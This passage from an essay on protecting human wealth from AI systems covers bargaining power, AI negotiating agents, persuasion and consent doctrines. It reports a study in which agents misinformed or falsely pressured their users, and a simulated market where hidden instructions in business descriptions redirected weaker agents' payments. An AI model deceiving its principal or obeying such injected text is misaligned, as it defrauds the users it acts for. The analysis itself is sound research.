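A spouse's bargaining position depends partly on what life would be like after leaving. In *Marital Violence, Human Development and Women's Property Status in India*, Panda and Agarwal (2005) tested whether property changes how husbands treat their wives. In 2001 they surveyed 502 women in one district of Kerala, a state where some communities traditionally passed property down the female line. Of the women who owned neither land nor a house, 49% said their husbands had hit, kicked, slapped or beaten them during the marriage, compared with 18% of those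 who owned only land, 10% of those who owned only a house and 7% of those who owned both. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for household spending, education, employment, support from relatives and neighbours, and whether the husband had seen his father beat his mother. With these adjustments, the odds of physical violence for a woman who owned only a house were about a tenth of those for a woman without property.

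Panda and Agarwal think property works mainly as a deterrent, because a husband knows that his wife can leave. Among women whose husbands had been violent, 12 of the 17 who owned property left home, compared with 31 of the 162 who did not. Three of those 12 owners came back, as did 21 of the 31 women without property. Husbands' families demanded dowry from owners at least as often as from other women. But only 3% of the owners who faced such demands said that their husbands or in-laws had beaten them over it, compared with 44% of the other women.

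The survey does not prove that property caused the difference. Parents who give a daughter a house may also choose her husband more carefully or take her side in a quarrel, and a violent husband may prevent his wife from acquiring property or make her give it up. Some of the groups were also small, with only 28 women owning land alone. The survey is still unusually relevant to a future without work because 68% of the women had no job. For those who did, a regular job was clearly associated with less violence on only one of the four measures, while a house was associated with less violence on all four.

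A defender of the personal-only rule could fairly cite these results, because the property that seems to have helped most was a home, which the rule already protects strongly. Panda and Agarwal did not study bank accounts or shares. They argue that a house has an advantage over earnings in this setting, because a woman on her own may be unable to rent a place to live even if she has the money.

Victorian Britain provides some evidence about financial wealth. Before 1870, a wife's movable property, including her money and investments, belonged to her husband. (Lawyers called this her "personal property", in the ordinary legal sense that Radin departed from.) He could manage her land and buildings but did not own them. The UK Parliament's *Act to amend the Law relating to the Property of Married Women*, which took effect in August 1870, gave a married woman her own wages and the investments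 she made with them, and gave further rights to women who married after that.

Combs (2006), in *Cui Bono?*, used the Act as a natural experiment, comparing couples who married before and after it. She gathered records on 1,200 shopkeepers, according to Fordham University, where she taught. Wives who married before the Act owned 23% of household property on average, while those who married after it owned 38%. The wives who married after it also put less of their own income, and more of their husbands', into property they controlled. Combs concludes that the Act greatly increased their bargaining power.

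The Act also changed what wives owned. In *A Measure of Legal Independence*, Combs (2005) found that women who married after it held less of their wealth in land and buildings and more in movable property. Fordham's account mentions stocks and bonds in particular. Before 1870, a wife who bought shares risked losing them to her husband, so this risk was in effect part of the price. In *The Price of Independence*, Combs estimated that the Act reduced that implicit price by 40%.

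English law before 1870 protected a wife's land better than her financial assets, and wives kept more of their wealth in land as a result. Under the personal-only rule, AI systems could take shares but not homes, so households might similarly put more money into houses and less into companies. They would then own less of a growing economy, even if no AI system ever took anything.

A larger share of household property does not prove that wives had a better bargain. Combs argues that Parliament was trying to stop fraud as much as to help wives. Shopkeepers about to go bankrupt had been placing property in trust for their wives to keep it from creditors, and the Act made wives liable for debts. Changes in how couples hid assets could have affected her figures without any change in power within the marriage. The growing number of women taking paid work in these years could also have affected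 them. On the other hand, the comparison may understate the Act's effect, because the rule about wages applied to women who were already married.

### The income from a share and its vote

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on its directors and major decisions. The income can support someone who refuses a poor offer, as savings can. The vote could also direct what the company does, which savings cannot do, but most households hold only a tiny fraction of the votes. If the couple with the shop own $20,000 of shares in a company worth $200 billion, and the shares pay 2% a year, they receive $400 a year and have one ten-millionth of the votes.

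A small shareholder has so little chance of changing the result of a vote that reading the company's papers hardly seems worth the time. According to *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2019), the accepted view is that small shareholders are "dispersed and rationally apathetic". *Shareholder Advocacy in Corporate Elections*, a student thesis, repeats an often-quoted estimate that 28% of individual investors vote, compared with 91% of institutions. Estimates like this are usually based on shares rather than people, and larger owners vote more often, so the proportion of individual investors who vote is probably below 28%.

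Brav and colleagues tested the accepted view on a nearly complete set of American ownership and voting records. They found that turnout rises with the size of a holding and the expected benefit of winning, and falls as voting becomes more burdensome. But an early version of the study, which used votes from 2015 to 2017, reported that individual shareholders as a group affected the outcome of as many proposals as the Big Three fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street), although individuals voted less often and less uniformly. Individuals were more likely to vote when a company had performed badly or a proposal was contested. These results show that individuals can together decide a vote, but not how often the vote changed what the company did, since many shareholder proposals are only advisory.

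Ordinary shareholders' votes matter much less in companies with dual-class shares, where founders hold stock with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder controls the company with just over 9% of the shares. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has around 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, so all the other shareholders together cannot outvote him. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sells a class of shares with no vote. Some newer AI companies have dual-class shares too. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, listed in New York in March 2025 with ten-vote shares for insiders, and the Chinese developer MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with extra voting rights for its founders' shares. Someone who buys ordinary shares in such companies gets part of the profits from AI but almost no say in how the company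 develops it.

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sometimes go to court. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts can set aside a deal that favours a controlling shareholder at the others' expense. This can give even a very small shareholder considerable power. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, which was worth about $56 billion at its peak. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in January 2024, but the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 and awarded Tornetta one dollar in damages.

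Delaware had meanwhile made it easier for controlling shareholders to avoid close court review of their deals. Under a 2024 ruling about the dating company Match Group, they needed approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the minority shareholders. A March 2025 statute, SB 21, made either approval enough except in deals that take a company private, so in other deals a controller who has the committee's approval no longer needs the minority's. The statute also narrowed the internal records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Supporters argued that the old rules encouraged wasteful lawsuits and were driving companies to other states. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute as constitutional.

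Companies can also move to states with stricter limits on lawsuits. Tesla reincorporated in Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets a company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they can sue on its behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3%, which would be $30 billion of shares at a company worth $1 trillion. A shareholder in Tornetta's position could no longer bring a case like his.

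These changes show why strong protection is hard to define. Delaware shareholders lost part of their power to resist a controller, and nobody asked for their individual consent. Yet they kept their shares, and the dividends stayed the same. A rule that forbids an AI system to change a holding would have to specify whether the holding includes the vote and the right to sue, or only the entry in the broker's records.

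### Two farm towns

The best-known evidence about small businesses comes from Walter Goldschmidt, an anthropologist who worked for the US Department of Agriculture in the 1940s. Politicians were arguing about whether a federal irrigation project in California should follow a law that limited cheap water to 160 acres per owner. Goldschmidt compared two towns in the San Joaquin Valley, Arvin and Dinuba, whose surrounding farms produced crops of about the same total value. The farms averaged nearly 500 acres around Arvin and fewer than 60 around Dinuba.

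He published the results most fully in *As You Sow* (1947). More than half of Dinuba's breadwinners were farmers, business owners or white-collar workers, compared with fewer than a fifth of Arvin's. Nearly two thirds of Arvin's breadwinners were farm labourers who worked for wages. Dinuba had 62 businesses to Arvin's 35, about 60% more retail trade, and more schools, parks and clubs. It also had its own elected town government, whereas Arvin depended on county officials, and this difference bears most directly on political influence.

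Goldschmidt attributed most of this to farm size. He reasoned that many owners of medium-sized farms would spend their money locally and take part in running the town, while a few large owners and many labourers would not. But Dinuba was also a generation older, so it had had more time to build schools and a government. The economists Michael Hayes and Alan Olmstead argued in 1984 that the towns were poorly matched for comparison, partly because their water and soil differed. Goldschmidt had planned to check his results in more towns, but by his own account the department cancelled that stage under political pressure.

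Researchers have since tried to repeat the comparison. A project backed by the state of California returned to the two towns in the 1970s and found that the gap had persisted, though this does not show what caused it. In 2008, the sociologist Linda Lobao and her colleague Curtis Stofferahn reviewed 51 later studies of industrial farming. They classified 57% as finding mostly harmful effects on communities, 25% as finding mixed effects and 18% as finding no harm. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but the count gives weak studies as much weight as good ones.

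Even if Goldschmidt was right about farm size, his work is indirect evidence about leverage. He measured living standards and civic life, which bargaining power could improve but many other things also affect. A typical Dinuba farmer also worked the land he owned, so the comparison cannot separate people's influence as owners from their influence as workers the town needed.

### Owners who have no labour to sell

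Almost all these people had jobs or could expect to find one, which affected how much leverage their wealth gave them. The workers in Austria, Norway and the United States mostly used money to get from one job to the next. A household that spends $4,000 a month can search for five months on savings of $20,000, then live on wages if it finds work. If there is no work to find, it runs out of money after five months, and the other side in a negotiation only has to wait. To refuse offers indefinitely, the household would have to live on the returns on its wealth. At 4% a year, that would take $1.2 million, which is 60 times its savings.

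The finding that a modest reserve provides most of the benefit holds only for people who have some other income to return to, such as wages or a public payment. Credit would help even less, because lenders who make unsecured loans to unemployed people rely on the borrowers' future wages for repayment.

The women in Kerala come closest to owners with no labour to sell. But a house protected a woman from her husband because she could live in it without him. A house would also protect a household from a landlord, but not from a company that sold the household food and electricity. The British wives are less useful as evidence here because most of their families lived by running a shop.

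The evidence that wealth lets people wait and refuse is therefore fairly good, at least over a few months, but there is much less evidence that wealth alone gives people influence. The landed aristocracy, for example, kept its money for longer than its power. A shareholder's vote is the most promising exception because it does not depend on the shareholder being useful to anyone. If households held most of the voting shares in AI companies and voted together, they could in principle direct those companies long after they stopped needing human workers. In practice, small shareholders often do not vote, founders often keep control, and the law can change what minority shareholders are able to do about it.

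## How AI could move wealth out of human hands lawfully

A company that runs AI systems would not need to take the couple's shares or their shop if it could get them to sell cheaply. They might sell through an agent that bargains badly, trade with someone who knows more than they do, or agree after a persuasive conversation. All of these are AI-mediated transfers, meaning transfers of wealth that an AI system negotiates, prices, recommends, carries out or persuades someone to make. They can be legal, and the owner agrees to them.

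The personal-only rule would not stop such transfers, since it lets AI systems take fungible wealth even from owners who object. Strong protection requires consent, so whether it would stop the transfers depends on what counts as consent. AI systems cannot own property today, so most of the gains go to other people, though some could end up in companies that no person really controls.

### Agents of unequal strength

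An AI agent is a system that acts for a user with little supervision, for example by finding a buyer and agreeing on a price. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for such agents to depend partly on how users weigh better decisions against less effort. If someone picks a cheap agent to save effort, it could end up bargaining against a much better one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people traded real belongings through AI agents. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated with one another without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each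 person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These gaps were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

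The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey showed participants the results of all four runs, so they had more to compare than someone selling a bicycle outside an experiment, who sees only one price.

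This was a pilot study in which volunteers traded cheap things with colleagues. The run that counted for real used only Opus agents, so nobody lost money by having a Haiku agent. Opus agents may also have found keener buyers, in which case the price gap overstates their skill at haggling, though finding a keen buyer is part of a good agent's job.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. If that holds more widely, owners cannot make up for a weak agent with better instructions, and people who can afford stronger agents will get better terms.

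People can lose more money through a weak AI agent when they trade expensive things. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate with older models. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with one received 7% to 14% less. If the couple sold their $300,000 shop through a weak agent, a 7% loss would cost them $21,000. The figures come from only 39 sales that every pair of models completed, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other markets.

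Some agents also wasted the advantage that money usually gives. Although their instructions discouraged it, several buyer agents told the seller how much they could spend, which invites a worse offer. They then paid more than the list price. Agents with larger budgets generally won smaller discounts. This is partly because an agent whose budget is below the list price can buy only at a discount, but paying above the list price is a mistake.

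A household that buys the AI agent with the best general test scores might still get a poor negotiator. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between suppliers and buyers, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the stronger one did better. For example, a buyer facing a seller that used GPT-5.2 kept 37.9% of the gains with GPT-5.2 and 35.2% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. But Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

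Most of the variation in how the two sides split the gains came from how patient the prompts told each agent to be. This fits the bargaining theory in which the side better able to wait gets more. It also suggests that savings could still help people who bargain through agents, since those who can wait can tell their agents so. But this only helps if the agent does wait, and some do not. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. An agent like these would accept an offer within seconds, even for a household with a year's savings that could compare offers for months.

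These experiments compare one agent with another. A person who bargained alone against a company's AI system might do worse than someone with a mediocre agent, and 46% of Anthropic's participants said they would pay for an agent to bargain for them. The danger comes from one side having better AI than the other, so giving people agents as good as the ones they face would remove much of it.

A rule that required only the owner's consent would prevent the crudest failures. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, one small model accepted prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases, and no user had agreed to that. But the rule would allow almost everything else, because the owners authorised their agents and the agents accepted the prices. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can already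 make a binding contract even if no person reviews what they do. A stricter rule could require owners to approve each deal, but people who thought Haiku's deals were fair would presumably have approved them.

Strong protection of the home would not help here either. If the couple asked a weak agent to sell their house, they would have consented to the sale, and neither rule would get them a better price.

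### Trading with someone who knows more

Suppose a share is worth either 90 or 110. The couple cannot tell which, so they would buy or sell it at 100. A firm whose AI system can tell will buy from them when the share is worth 110 and sell to them when it is worth 90. The couple lose 10 either way, although 100 was a reasonable price given what they knew.

Economists measured losses of this kind before modern AI existed. In *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean (2009) studied every trade on the Taiwan stock market from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individual investors' returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their total losses came to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions, such as fund managers and foreign investment firms, gained 1.5 percentage points a year.

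Commissions and transaction taxes took about two thirds of the 3.8 points, which leaves roughly 1.3 points for bad trades and bad timing. Nearly all of the losses on the trades themselves came from orders that investors had priced to go through at once, so impatient trading lost money in Taiwan too. The institutions belonged to people or managed people's money, so the transfer was mostly from some people to others. An AI system that analysed public information better than any fund manager could widen the gap, but these figures do not show by how much.

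The personal-only rule would not prevent such trades. Nor would a bare consent rule, because the investors chose to make them. Courts have long accepted that one side of a trade may know more than the other. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant had bought tobacco after learning, before the public did, that the War of 1812 was over. The price soon rose by 30% to 50%. The US Supreme Court held that the merchant had no duty to tell the seller the news, provided he did not mislead the seller. Later laws forbid some trades on inside information, but a firm may still profit from understanding public information better than everyone else.

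Ordinary investors can mostly avoid this kind of loss by trading rarely. Someone who buys a broad index fund and keeps it for 30 years gives better-informed traders few chances to profit from what they know. The loss is harder to avoid when people sell something once in a lifetime, such as a shop, a farm or the rights to the minerals under it. An AI company might foresee that land near a power station will be worth five times as much in ten years. If it offered 20% above today's market price, many owners would gladly sell.

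### Persuasion

AI systems can also persuade owners to give up their wealth. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The systems also out-persuaded champion debaters.

This is strong evidence that AI can affect what people do with money as well as what they say they believe, but weaker evidence that it could talk people out of their life savings. We can't tell from a ratio of three to one how much people would give up if more were at stake, and donors may be glad afterwards that they gave. A persuasive system is also likely to face others, including any that advise the owner of the savings.

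People worry about persuasion by AI partly because of its scale. A charity has to hire and train each canvasser, so it visits the streets where it expects to raise the most. An AI system can hold a separate conversation with every household in a country and remember what each one said last time. Accuracy is another concern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 participants by Hackenburg and other researchers, found that training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The study was about political opinion, but a developer who trained a model to sell investments could easily face the same trade-off.

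A bare consent rule gives very little protection against persuasion, because persuasion works by producing consent. An AI system could not empty the couple's account under this rule, but it could persuade them to empty it themselves. Personal property would be just as exposed, since a system could persuade someone to sell a grandmother's clock or sign over a house without breaking either rule.

### Fraud and unreliable records

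Fraud differs from the other routes because it is already illegal and both rules would forbid it. Even weak protection requires compensation or a good enough reason, and fraud involves neither, so the difficulty is in enforcing the rules.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the finance director and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to accounts the fraudsters controlled. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, but that total does not separate out cases in which criminals used AI.

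The Arup employee had authority to make the payments, and the bank received instructions from the right person. Requiring consent gives people a reason to fake it, so the rule is only as good as the methods for checking who agreed and what they knew. Criminals can also deceive an owner's agent. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, some businesses hid false instructions in their own descriptions for customers' agents to read. Weaker models often sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely.

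A broader argument is that owners keep their wealth only while they can get reliable information about it and prove their claim to someone who will enforce it. Shares and bank balances are recorded claims, and most owners know what they own only from what a screen shows them. If malicious software controlled everything an investor saw online, it could make her brokerage account show that her shares had become worthless, and make the news sites and video channels she trusts appear to explain why. She might then sell for almost nothing or give up trying to recover the money. In a subtler case, the records are accurate, but insiders arrange to buy out small shareholders at a low price, and the shareholders don't find out in time to sue.

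The extreme version seems unlikely to affect many people at once. Changing what one investor sees does not change the broker's records or the share register, and she could visit a branch or ask a friend to check. The argument is stronger when an owner has to act before a deadline, or when the institutions that keep the records can no longer tell genuine documents from fakes. The couple's house has a practical advantage here, because an altered web page could not convince them that they had lost a house they are living in.

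### How fast people's share could shrink

Small losses can matter a great deal if they continue. Suppose the world's total wealth grows at a rate g each year and the wealth that people own grows more slowly, at g − λ. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the yearly rate at which people fall behind, whatever the cause. After t years:

people's share = starting share × e^(−λt)

The growth rate g cancels out, so only λ determines how fast the share falls. The share halves after about 0.69/λ years, which is 35 years if λ is 2% and 14 years if λ is 5%.

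People could grow much richer while this happened. With g at 10% and λ at 5%, their wealth would grow by 5% a year. After 14 years it would have doubled while total wealth quadrupled, halving their share. They would be disempowered in relative terms, but their living standards would not fall, at least until AI companies began to outbid them for land and energy. Their wealth would shrink in absolute terms only if λ were larger than g.

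These values of λ are assumptions, and no known study measures λ. The experiments with AI agents measured price gaps in single deals. Turning such a gap into a value of λ requires knowing how much of people's wealth passes through such deals each year and who receives the gains. For example, a household with $200,000 might make $50,000 of purchases a year through an agent that pays 2% too much. It would lose $1,000 a year, or 0.5% of its wealth. If it also sold a $100,000 asset once every ten years for 10% too little, it would lose another 0.5% a year on average. Its λ would then be 1%, and its share would take 69 years to halve. If λ equalled the rate at which Taiwanese investors lost money to better-informed traders, people's share would halve in about 53 years.

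Even these estimates are probably too high for people as a group, because much of what one household loses today goes to companies that other households own. So the evidence about bargaining and trading does not by itself support a λ as high as 5%. That would take a much larger disadvantage, or the large leak of new growth to AI agents that critics of ownership fear. (If g is 10%, a leak of half of all growth equals a λ of 5%.) A λ of 1% or 2% is easier to imagine, and people would still lose most of their share within a century or two.

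The arithmetic also shows why owners might not react. In the example with g at 10%, every household that kept pace with the average would see its balance rise each year and would have agreed to every deal it made. Its accounts would not show that people's share of wealth was falling.

### What should count as consent

Transfers that result from unequal bargaining, better-informed trading or persuasion can all pass a test that requires only the owner's agreement. A rule that strongly protects fungible wealth therefore needs a standard for valid consent, or it will mostly stop transfers that are already illegal. Courts have developed several doctrines for similar problems between people, and a designer could borrow them.

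Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a deal if one side used unfair persuasion on someone it dominated or who had good reason to trust it. In a well-known American case, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a schoolteacher had been arrested and released on bail, and had gone 40 hours without sleep. Two school officials came to his flat and urged him to resign at once. He signed, but later tried to withdraw his resignation. The California appeal court let his claim go ahead and listed warning signs of undue influence, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, several persuaders against one person, and claims that there is no time to consult an adviser.

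An AI system could easily show such signs. It could raise the subject of a sale at two in the morning, say that the offer ends in ten minutes, and bring in a second AI system to agree with it. A rule against these tactics would be fairly easy to write, and the record of the conversation would show whether the system had followed it. But a very persuasive system might convince many owners to sell without pressuring them, while being polite, accurate and patient.

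The doctrine of undue influence has a second part that may suit AI better. In English law, when one person trusts another to look after their affairs and then agrees to a deal that ordinary motives don't easily explain, a court can presume undue influence unless the trusted person shows that the decision was free. Many people already ask AI assistants for advice about money and health. If a household sold its shares to the company that runs its regular assistant, on that assistant's advice, it would be reasonable to make the company prove that the household had decided freely.

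In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords set out what a cautious lender should do when a wife puts up her home as security for her husband's business debts. The lender should get written confirmation from a solicitor that she has received proper advice. The solicitor should explain the risks to her in person, without her husband present. For a sale involving AI, the equivalent might be advice from an AI agent that a different company supplies and that gains nothing from the sale. The advice would help less if both AIs ran on the same underlying model, since they might miss the same risks.

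Unconscionability covers unfair terms as well as unfair pressure. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), an American court described it as one party's lack of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favour the other party. A New York court applied the doctrine to price in *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), where a family receiving welfare had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300.

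The doctrine of unconscionability could protect an owner whose agent sold a business for a third of its value. It would not help someone who received 7% too little, because courts that intervened over gaps of that size would soon be reviewing every ordinary bargain. A company could stay well within the limit in every deal and still gain a lot across millions of them, so the doctrine is a poor defence against a λ of 1% or 2%.

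An owner's agent owes the owner a duty of loyalty. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. A seller's estate agent who secretly works for the buyer breaks this duty even if the price is fair. A principal can agree to a conflict of interest only after the agent has disclosed the facts that matter. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI system does not itself owe the duty. To extend the duty, a legislature or court would have to place it on the company that supplies the system.

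Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner argued in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that developers should minimise and disclose conflicts of interest in AI systems and put users' interests first. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt starts from agency law but doubts that its usual remedies will be enough, because monitoring and incentives work less well on agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Researchers have begun to test for such problems with *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal agents that belong to their users and bargain for them under pressure from institutions.

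AI agents can also be disloyal without a commercial conflict of interest. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which an agent either worked from fixed instructions or could consult a user, played by another AI model, who had to approve the final deal. With a user present, the agent's side did 13.7% better on average, but in 14.3% of these games the agent misinformed or unfairly pressured the user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. No company stood to profit from this, and it did not get the agents better deals.

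The study matters for any rule that relies on the owner's approval, because an owner who approves a deal after a false report has not given informed consent. It also shows that approval alone adds little. When the simulated user answered only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the improvement in terms disappeared. When the user gave real guidance at the start and then stayed passive, about half of the improvement remained. People who tap "approve" without reading would probably get about as much protection as the passive user did.

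A loyal agent can still get its user a worse deal than a stronger agent would. Haiku's users got worse prices than Opus's, although Haiku was apparently trying just as hard for them. Agency law also requires agents to be reasonably careful and competent, but an agent can meet that standard and still lose to a more capable one. A remedy would have to address the difference in ability, such as by telling owners how their agent compares with the other side's, or by requiring a company to give the people it bargains with access to an agent as strong as its own. The second option would be expensive, and owners would have reason to distrust an agent that their opponent had paid for.

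A designer could combine these ideas and vary them with the amount at stake. An AI agent could buy groceries under a general authorisation. Before it sold a business, or more than a tenth of someone's savings, the rule might require an accurate written account of the offer, advice from an independent agent and time to reconsider. European Union law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. It makes an exception where the price depends on financial markets, because a buyer could otherwise wait two weeks and cancel only if the price had fallen. The same problem would arise if owners could undo a share sale, so a delay before the sale becomes binding on either side would work better than a right to cancel afterwards.

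Each safeguard has drawbacks for the people it protects. A couple who need money for an operation may not be able to wait two weeks, and buyers will offer less for a business if the sale might fall through. Friedman's dissident, who could buy paper from any supplier without explaining himself, would have less freedom if he first had to satisfy an official or an AI system that he had chosen well. Consent should therefore be judged by how the owner came to agree, and owners should decide for themselves whether a sale is wise. Under such a standard, well-informed owners could still sell everything they had at a fair price, as free owners have often done.

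Courts apply all of these doctrines to one transaction at a time, so they would not notice a fall in the share of wealth that people own. Somebody would have to track how much people owned and how quickly it was changing, which is closer to the work of a national statistics office than of a court.

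## Whether companies and institutions need strong protection

A statistics office that tracked people's share of wealth would have to count what they hold through companies and other organisations. A teacher's pension fund, for example, owns the shares, office blocks and power lines that will pay for her pension, while she has a claim on the fund for an income. American pension funds and retirement accounts alone hold more than $40 trillion. People also own things together through family firms, unions, cooperatives, churches, charities and tribes.

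The personal-only rule would give strong protection to almost nothing that companies and institutions own, because a company has no personal property in Radin's sense. Radin accepted this result. Clark quotes her view that there is a strong case for treating corporate property as fungible, since a company that exists to make profits should be indifferent between an asset and its market price in cash. Radin also remarked that aircraft noise takes more from a resident who can hear it than from a company that cannot.

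An AI system that must respect only personal property could not take a union member's wedding ring, but it could take the union's strike fund if it had a good enough reason.

### How a company keeps its assets together

A group that wants to make contracts as a single party needs someone with authority to sign for it and assets that the other side can claim if the group breaks the contract. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that company law is essential mainly because it creates a separate pool of such assets.

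The separation works in two directions. Limited liability stops the company's creditors from taking the shareholders' homes. The opposite barrier stops the shareholders' personal creditors from taking the company's assets, and Hansmann and Kraakman think it matters more. If a woman who owns a fifth of her family's bakery goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares but not the ovens, and they usually cannot close the bakery unless most of the other shareholders agree. In a simple partnership, they could generally force the partners to wind up the business. Charities have the strongest barrier, because the creditors of someone a charity helps have no claim on any part of it.

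The owners could hardly create this barrier by contract, because they would need the agreement of everyone who might ever lend to any of them. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) says the theory has "unrivaled supremacy" among scholars of business law.

Company law also protects the pooled assets from the owners themselves. Once a business incorporated, neither shareholders nor their heirs could take their money back without the board's approval. Blair (2003), in *Locking in Capital*, argues that this is a large part of why incorporation became so popular in the nineteenth century. Americans had chartered only 335 business corporations by 1800, but there were nearly 500,000 by 1890. One of Blair's examples is the sewing machine company I. M. Singer. Isaac Singer had more than 20 children by several women, and any of these heirs might have wanted cash instead of a share in the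 business. After the firm incorporated in 1863, they could inherit stock but could not break up the business to get their money out.

Locking in assets also strengthens a group's bargaining position. Suppose 200 farmers own similar plots beside a power line, and an AI company needs any 150 of them for data centres. The project would create $150 million of value beyond what the land is worth for farming. If the farmers negotiate separately, each knows the company can do without their plot, so they undercut one another until they get little more than the farmland price. If a cooperative owns all the plots and the company has no other site, the Nash bargaining solution splits the gain equally, giving the cooperative $75 million, or $375,000 for each farmer.

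But if members could withdraw their plots at will, the company could offer $400,000 to each of the first 150 farmers to leave. Those farmers would do better than if they stayed, the company would pay $60 million instead of $75 million, and the other 50 would get nothing. The cooperative can hold out only if its members cannot easily leave with their land. (Competition law often forbids independent sellers to fix a price together, though American farm cooperatives have had a partial exemption since 1922.)

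In the 2022 sale of Twitter, the company acted for owners who could not have acted alone. *Taking Personhood Seriously* (Raz, 2023) explains that Twitter's directors owed their duties to the company, not directly to its shareholders. They could therefore resist a high-priced takeover offer at first. They later agreed to sell for $44 billion. When the buyers tried to back out, Twitter filed a lawsuit that a person with 50 shares could not have afforded, and the buyers completed the deal.

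Weak protection of an organisation's assets would undo much of this. An AI system could take the land from the cooperative at the farmland price, without having to tempt any farmer to leave. It could therefore break up a pool that the members' creditors and heirs could not.

Blair acknowledges that lock-in can also leave a minority shareholder in a small company stuck with shares that nobody will buy and that pay no dividends. Lock-in also depends heavily on government. In a *Yale Law Journal* study of six historical societies, Zhang and Morley argue that strangers cannot cooperate on the scale of a business corporation unless a modern state enforces the terms. Late imperial China adopted a modern company statute, but few businesses used it at first. If AI weakened states, people could lose the wealth they hold through large organisations sooner than the cash they keep at home.

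### Attachment to an organisation

The bargaining argument treats a company as a tool for its owners. Some legal scholars go further and say that people can be attached to an organisation much as Radin thought they are attached to a home. Clark makes this claim for family businesses and adds that many employees treat their workplace as a second home, decorating it with family photographs.

Yuille, in *Corporations, Property, & Personhood*, extends the idea to corporations of any size. She argues that people develop "identity property" through them, an interest that helps make them who they are and that they may value above profit. Her examples include Hobby Lobby, a craft shop chain that its owners run on Christian principles. She mainly wants to explain why companies do things that seem bad for profits, including the misconduct at Lehman Brothers before the bank failed in 2008. So her theory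 does not show that the law should protect every such attachment. Radin excluded unhealthy attachments, which might include a banker's need to keep taking risks with other people's money.

The people most attached to a large company may own none of it. A machinist who has worked at a plant for 30 years could lose more from its closure than any investor, but strong protection of the company would give the machinist no say in whether the board closes the plant.

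Radin's test works better for some groups than for companies. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux because the government had taken the Black Hills, which are sacred to them. They asked for the land instead and still have not accepted the money, which has grown with interest to more than $1 billion. Money does not replace what they lost, even though no individual Sioux owned the hills. A designer who kept the personal-only rule could at least extend it to holdings such as a tribe's sacred land or a congregation's church. This would not protect a strike fund or a pension.

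### Companies with no people in them

The danger of strongly protecting every organisation is that wealth no person controls could become as secure as a household's savings. AI systems cannot own property under present law, but companies can, and an AI system can run a company.

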